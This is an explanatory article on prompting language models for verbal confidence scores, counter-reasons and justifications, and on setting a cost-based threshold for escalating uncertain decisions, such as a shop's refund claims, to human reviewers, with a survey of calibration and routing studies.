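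The advice not to argue for the answer has broader support. People relied more on a model's verdict when they saw reasons for it, whether they were checking facts, making predictions about students and incomes, or screening proposals, but they were not significantly more accurate than with simpler help. Only the fact-checking study specifically examined cases where the model's confidence was low.

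The advice to keep the justification short is partly an inference. Steyvers and colleagues showed that extra length raises trust without helping people spot errors, but their shortest version contained no evidence. A test of length alone would have to keep the evidence the same and vary only the number of words.

None of these experiments tested a sentence that states the open question or what would settle it. The advice to include one is based on the reviewer's task and on the finding that people who knew when to doubt a model still couldn't correct it. A team could easily test it by giving half its reviewers the quote alone and the other half the quote with the open question, then comparing their accuracy and speed.

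## How are the parts put together, and how can one tell whether they work?

A single prompt can request an answer, counter-reasons, a score on a defined scale and a justification. No study seems to have tested all four together, so a team that uses such a prompt has to test it on cases with known outcomes. The team also has to set the score below which a person reviews the case.

### A complete prompt for the refund case

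In the refund case, a customer wants to return headphones after wearing them for ten minutes, and the shop refunds opened items "if they are unused". Software fills in the items in braces:

> Decide whether the shop should refund this order. Use only the policy and the claim below.
>
> Policy: {full text of the returns policy}
>
> Claim: {customer's message, order and delivery dates, condition of the item}
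>
> Reply with these five parts, in this order.
>
> Analysis: Make the best case for refunding and the best case for refusing, then compare them.
>
> Answer: Write "refund" or "refuse". Do not change it later in the reply.
>
> Counter-reasons: Give up to two reasons why the answer could be wrong. Each must name a clause, a date or a missing record that a person could check. If you find none, write "none found".
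>
> Confidence: Write a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer is correct. "Correct" means that the returns team would decide the same way after checking the whole file. 0 means certainly wrong, 50 means both decisions are equally likely to be correct, and 100 means certainly right. 60 means 6 in 10 answers like this are right, and 80 means 8 in 10 are.
>
> Justification: In at most two sentences, quote the passage or state the fact the decision depends on, say what it leaves uncertain, and name the information that would resolve that. Do not argue for your answer. If you have no specific doubt, write "no specific doubt".

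The opening line restricts the model to documents that a reviewer can also open. The policy line includes the whole policy, not just section 4, because another section may define "unused". The claim line includes the delivery date because the 30-day limit may start on that date. The order of the five parts matters because the model can base its score only on text that comes before it.

The analysis has to include arguments for both sides, since reasoning that only supports the answer does little to improve calibration. A reasoning model does this work before its visible reply, so its prompt can omit the analysis line. The answer line allows only two exact words, so that software can read the answer reliably. It also forbids changing the answer, because models sometimes make their work worse when they revise it. Since the answer can't change, a score below 50 means that the other decision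 looks more likely, and such a case should go to a person.

The counter-reason line requires something checkable and allows "none found" so that the model does not object to every answer. The limit of two leaves less room for trivial objections.

The confidence line has to define "correct" because the policy doesn't specify whether a ten-minute trial counts as use. Without the definition, a 60 could mean that the clause is ambiguous or that the model can't predict what the returns team would do. The frequency wording lets the shop compare the scores with its records. Naming 60 and 80 may lead the model to write those numbers more often, so the test should include a count of both.

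The justification is for the reviewer. Software can show it with the claim and the policy, and hide the answer, the score and the counter-reasons until the reviewer has decided. It has to hide the counter-reasons because they reveal which answer they argue against.

One variant uses two calls instead of one. The first produces the analysis and the answer. The second, in a new session, presents that answer as a proposed decision and requests the other three parts. This avoids the extra confidence that models have in answers that appear in their own turn.

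### When to escalate

The prompt doesn't tell the model when to escalate. Software can decide that from the score and the costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right, $h$ the chance that a reviewer's decision is right, $E$ the cost of an error and $R$ the cost of a review. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$. Escalating costs $R$ for the review, plus $(1-h)E$ for the reviewer's own errors. Escalation is cheaper when

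$$(1-p)E > R + (1-h)E, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad (h-p)\,E > R.$$

A review is therefore worth its cost when $p < h - R/E$. Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $10 ($E$), a review costs $1.50 ($R$), and reviewers are right 90 percent of the time ($h$). The threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. At a probability of 0.60, a review prevents $3 of expected losses, which justifies its cost. At 0.80, it prevents only $1, which is less than the review costs.

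*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a reviewer who is never wrong. The threshold is then $1 - R/E$, or 0.85 with the same costs, so using it when reviewers do make mistakes sends more cases to people than is worthwhile. The paper also proves that costs rise with any constant bias in the probabilities. Scores that are all 10 points too high have the same effect as a threshold set 10 points too low.

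The example of 100 answers with stated scores of 95, 80 and 60 shows the effect of this bias. The rule escalates answers that score below 75, so it escalates only the 20 answers scored 60. If the scores are replaced with the observed accuracies of 80, 70 and 45 percent, the answers scored 80 also fall below the threshold, and the rule escalates 50.

| Scores used with the threshold of 0.75 | Cases escalated | Errors left | Total cost |
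|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept every answer | 0 | 30 | $300 |
| As stated | 20 | 21 | $240 |
| Observed accuracies | 50 | 15 | $225 |
| 15 points off every score | 50 | 15 | $225 |
| 30 points off every score | 100 | 10 | $250 |
| Six wrong answers moved from 95 to 60, then observed accuracies | 56 | 9.6 | $180 |

The remaining errors include those made by reviewers. A uniform shift of the right size saves exactly as much as recalibration, but one that is too large sends everything to review. The differential shift in the last row saves another $45, which no recalibration of the original scores could do.

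These figures assume that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time in every band, which is optimistic if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Reviewing the middle band is worthwhile only if reviewers are right on more than 85 percent of its cases, and reviewing the bottom band only if they are right on more than 60 percent. A team should therefore measure $h$ on the kind of case it plans to escalate.

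The cost of a review also rises when reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this effect. Each new case adds to a queue and delays the others, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. If the backlog adds $1 in delay costs per case, the shop's threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.65 and the middle band no longer goes to review. In the paper's experiments on medical exam questions, ignoring the queue made no difference while reviewers could clear each case before the next arrived, but it raised costs once cases piled up.

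The model only needs to supply a probability, because one line of software can then decide without error whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that two models made mistakes when they had to decide this themselves, even with the costs in the prompt. Each model was given a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on such cases, so the correct choice took only arithmetic. When a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, the model should have escalated whenever that accuracy was below 75 percent. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0 percent of the time without the costs or extended thinking, 63.9 percent with the costs alone, 61.9 percent with extended thinking alone, and 78.8 percent with both. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1 percent with both.

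### Does low confidence pick the cases where people help?

The rule depends on the difference between $h$ and $p$, so a low $p$ alone is not enough. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. They averaged the model's stated confidence over repeated replies, recalibrated it, and used it to choose between the model's answer and the majority answer of about three people. This raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers out of 952.

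On a set of questions with the lowest confidence scores, the model was right 37.7 percent of the time and people without help 28.4 percent. The low scores did correspond to hard questions, but because people did even worse on them than the model, the escalation rule implies that review would have made results worse even if it were free. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3 percent, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Many of the questions came from graduate-level science tests, so the result may not apply to a returns team that knows its own policy.

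*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by an overlapping team, who chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. They collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, on questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a reply was deceptive. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so a system that chose the right answer whenever either gave it would have reached 78.0 percent.

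Shi and colleagues tried to get some of that gain with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, recalibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the result in favour of routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Stated confidence predicted to some extent whether the model was right, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, but good routing also depends on whether a person would be right. One threshold or rule also had to work for all the datasets, whereas a team with a single task can fit its own.

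People were again worse at correcting the model when they had its help. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7 percent of the time without help, but only 20.6 percent of the time when they saw three candidate answers with reasons, even though the order was random and the model's confidence was hidden. These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment would be, but they agree with the over-reliance found in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. In that study, however, routing items to unassisted people did help.

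A reviewer may also recognize an error but be unable to fix it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by review value, which is the chance of an error, multiplied by how easily someone could repair it and how serious it is, and divided by the cost of the review. They tested the ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value each caught nearly 144 wrong answers. But the evidence contained a definite correction for about 43 of those caught by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those caught by review value.

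No people took part in that test, and the researchers set the ease of repair for each type of error themselves. Their ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. It left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, since such answers have no obvious correction. The headphone case is similar, because no number in the file determines what "unused" means, yet a shop would want a person to decide that. Ranking by ease of repair is therefore better suited to factual errors than to judgment calls.

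A team can also escalate part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and calculated which ones a person should assess when a model has already assessed them all. In the simplest form of their method, the value of a human view on aspect $j$ is

$$\beta_j^2 \,\operatorname{Var}(H_{j\perp}).$$

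$H_{j\perp}$ is the part of the human judgment that the model's assessments can't predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part affects the final score. If a model rates every paper two points too high on clarity, its ratings differ greatly from people's, but one can subtract the two points without asking anyone. If it gives all papers nearly the same mark for rigour, those marks do little to predict people's judgments, so there is much more to ask people about.

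On up to 3,408 conference papers, human views on three aspects predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as views on all ten. Choosing the aspects on which the model and the human differed most worked much worse. A model extracted the human views from published reviews, so the predictions were probably more accurate than they would be in practice. By the same reasoning, in the refund example it would be better to ask the returns team about the word "unused" and leave the 30-day limit to the model.

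### Routing in grading and literature screening

Routing has worked better in grading, where the grader that takes over is clearly more accurate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tested it on 2,100 judgments about whether a student had met a criterion in a mathematics conversation. A small model graded first, and a larger model from the same family took over when the small model's stated confidence fell below a threshold. The table shows agreement with the majority of three experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

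| Family | Threshold | Share escalated | Small model alone | With escalation | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 77 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT | 80 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini | 99 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude pair cost 76 percent less than using the large model throughout, with no statistically detectable loss of agreement. The Gemini pair did lose agreement, because the small Gemini model gave nearly every judgment a score close to 100.

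The cases that the small Claude model escalated were hard for the large one too, which had a kappa of only 0.471 on them. They also tended to be hard for people. The small model's average confidence was 91 when all three experts agreed and 83 when they split. If such cases go to one human grader, that grader will be less reliable than usual, so the value of $h$ for the whole task would be too high for these cases.

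*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) sends uncertain answers to teachers, whose corrections also help train the model. With confidence corrected by temperature scaling, the system graded 35 to 65 percent of short answers on its own, at a level of agreement the researchers count as expert quality. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) adds that the threshold has to suit the model's distribution of scores, as the thresholds of 77, 80 and 99 in the table also show.

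One study of literature screening found a negative result, but it is hard to interpret. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in eight drug reviews, and label its confidence high, medium or low. They report an area under the curve of 0.53, near chance. If they measured how well confidence ranked papers by relevance, as is usual in screening, a confident exclusion counted the same as a confident inclusion, and the result would be little help in judging whether the model was more confident when it was right.

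In one version, the same model reviewed a paper again if its first reply showed low or medium confidence or contained words such as "might". The second prompt added a separate classifier's verdict. The model reviewed 22 percent of the papers again and changed none of its decisions. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that models can't resolve their own uncertain cases.

Their other figures suggest a fault in the software. Average token use was the same as with one pass, although the second calls should have raised it by more than a quarter. The two-pass version also scored significantly better on F1, which combines precision and recall, and this is hard to explain if no decision changed. The program stored replies under a key that didn't include the wording of the prompt, so the second pass may have retrieved the first reply. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its results.

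### Testing the parts on labelled cases

To test the refund prompt, the shop needs past claims with decisions that the returns team has checked. The claims should be a random sample of all claims, because escalated ones are harder than average. The shop then runs several versions of the prompt on the same claims.

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Plain request for an answer and a score | The starting point |
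| Plain request plus recalibration | Whether the full prompt does more than lower the scores |
| Two plain replies with averaged scores | Whether extra computation alone would help |
| Full prompt | The combined effect |
| Full prompt without counter-reasons | What the counter-reasons add |
| Full prompt with only 0 and 100 defined | What the definitions in between add |
| Full prompt without the justification | Whether asking for one changes the score |

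Each version of the prompt should score the same answers, so the team can generate the answers once and insert them into each version. Otherwise a version may look better calibrated only because its answers are better. A separate run of the complete prompt then shows whether the added instructions change accuracy. Removing the request for a justification could still affect the score, even though the justification comes after it, because the model receives the request before scoring.

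Half of the claims are used to fit a recalibration curve for each version, and the other half to test it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and state how likely each rating was to be close to the human one. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 0.441 to 0.033, which makes a recalibrated plain prompt hard to beat on calibration. But the corrected scores often bunched near the model's average accuracy, so they were of little use for choosing which ratings to check. Where marked cases exist, a new prompt is therefore worth adding only if it improves AUROC, or the Brier score after recalibration.

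Each figure needs a confidence interval. If 150 of 500 test answers are wrong and AUROC is 0.70, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. With 30 wrong answers out of 100, it runs from about 0.59 to 0.81, which is too wide to judge most prompt changes. Comparing two versions of the prompt on the same claims is more precise. The team draws claims at random with replacement, calculates the difference in AUROC between the versions, and repeats this several thousand times. If the middle 95 percent of the differences includes zero, the team hasn't shown that the part helps.

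The team should also apply the escalation rule to each version and compare total costs, since a gain in AUROC may come entirely from scores far from the threshold. They should choose the threshold using the first half of the claims as well. In the Khan Academy grading study, choosing it on the test data made almost no difference, but that study had 2,100 judgments.

None of this tests whether the justification helps reviewers. To test that, the team can randomly choose which reviewers see it, then report their accuracy separately for claims the model got right and claims it got wrong. The separate figures matter because overall accuracy can change little while people catch far fewer of the model's errors, as Shi and colleagues found.

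After launch, the shop only learns whether the model was right on the claims it escalates. Saketos and colleagues point out that this can make a mistake permanent. If the first few reviewed answers at a score of 80 happen to be right, the system starts accepting every 80 and gets no later evidence that could correct it. Their algorithm guards against this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A simpler safeguard is to also review a small random sample of accepted answers, weighted to represent all the accepted ones.

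A prompt needs to be tested again with each new version of the model, even if the prompt stays the same. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate predictions had to be before each model escalated only half of its cases. The figure was 91 percent for GPT-5-nano and 53 percent for GPT-5-mini, and neither the size of a model nor its family predicted it. With a threshold carried over from the old model, the new one could therefore escalate far too many or too few cases.

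### Repeated sampling

Asking the same question several times is the simplest alternative to a longer prompt. In most of the direct comparisons, agreement among the replies has separated right from wrong answers better than a single stated score. This requires several calls per claim, but the shop could repeat the question only for claims whose score is near the threshold.

Agreement can be badly calibrated when a model makes the same mistake every time. In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues on four sets of texts, agreement had a higher ECE than stated confidence in seven of eight models. For GPT-5-mini, the ECE was 0.654 for agreement and 0.466 for stated confidence. In the headphone case, if the model reads "unused" strictly in every reply, agreement is perfect and the ambiguity goes unnoticed, whereas a counter-reason could reveal it in one reply.

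### Showing the model its past record

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, give a model a record of its own past scores. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game in which it answers a four-option question and states a confidence $c$. It then gets points:

$$\text{right: } 30\log_2(4c) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } 30\log_2\!\left(\tfrac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)$$

At a confidence of 90, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99, a right answer gains only 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The expected score is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The record of all the rounds, with a note such as "overconfident", then goes in front of every new question, followed by an instruction to think step by step.

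The table shows averages for four models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of questions.

| Prompt | Share right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Five samples, scored by agreement | 0.605 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.678 |
| Record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
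| Record and reasoning | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues emphasize that the full method reduced ECE by 58 percent, but reasoning alone accounts for most of the reduction, largely because it produced more right answers. Adding the record to the reasoning lowered ECE further but made AUROC slightly worse. For o3-mini, the record reduced AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684, with or without the reasoning. The record therefore seems to lower confidence scores more than it helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

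The game's scoring rule may not matter much either. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule in which the gain and the loss are equal, and the results were nearly as good. This rule doesn't reward honesty, although they describe it that way, because a player whose chance of being right is above one half does best by always stating the highest confidence allowed. Perhaps the model benefits just from seeing a list of confident answers that turned out wrong. The 50 questions come with known answers, so the same data could have been used to fit a recalibration curve, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

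### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can change how a model chooses its confidence scores, but it requires access to the model's weights and many marked answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its replies. One such method gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that nearly always writes a high score rarely tries a low one, so it gets little chance to learn when a low score would bring a higher reward.

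The researchers therefore first train the model on examples with many different scores, in a stage called CalibSFT. The target score for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt, which counts as 100 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 60 percent of its attempts, a right attempt gets a target of 80 and a wrong one a target of 30. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and also tested it on other subjects.

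| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The gain in AUROC on mathematics was larger than most prompts have achieved, and the model gives only one reply per question. The gain was much smaller on other subjects, and CalibSFT alone made AUROC worse. The paper reports that AUROC did not rise during reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.719 to 0.824 on the test sets.

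A small mistake in selecting the training data can undo the benefit. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan was to keep only questions for which the most common answer was right. As a result, almost all the remaining targets were high. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on trivia questions from 57.2 to 49.6 percent.

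In an unplanned test, Cacioli then dropped the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5 or 95, so anyone using it could set only one useful threshold. Accuracy was still only 49.7 percent, and some of the answers the model had learned from were wrong.
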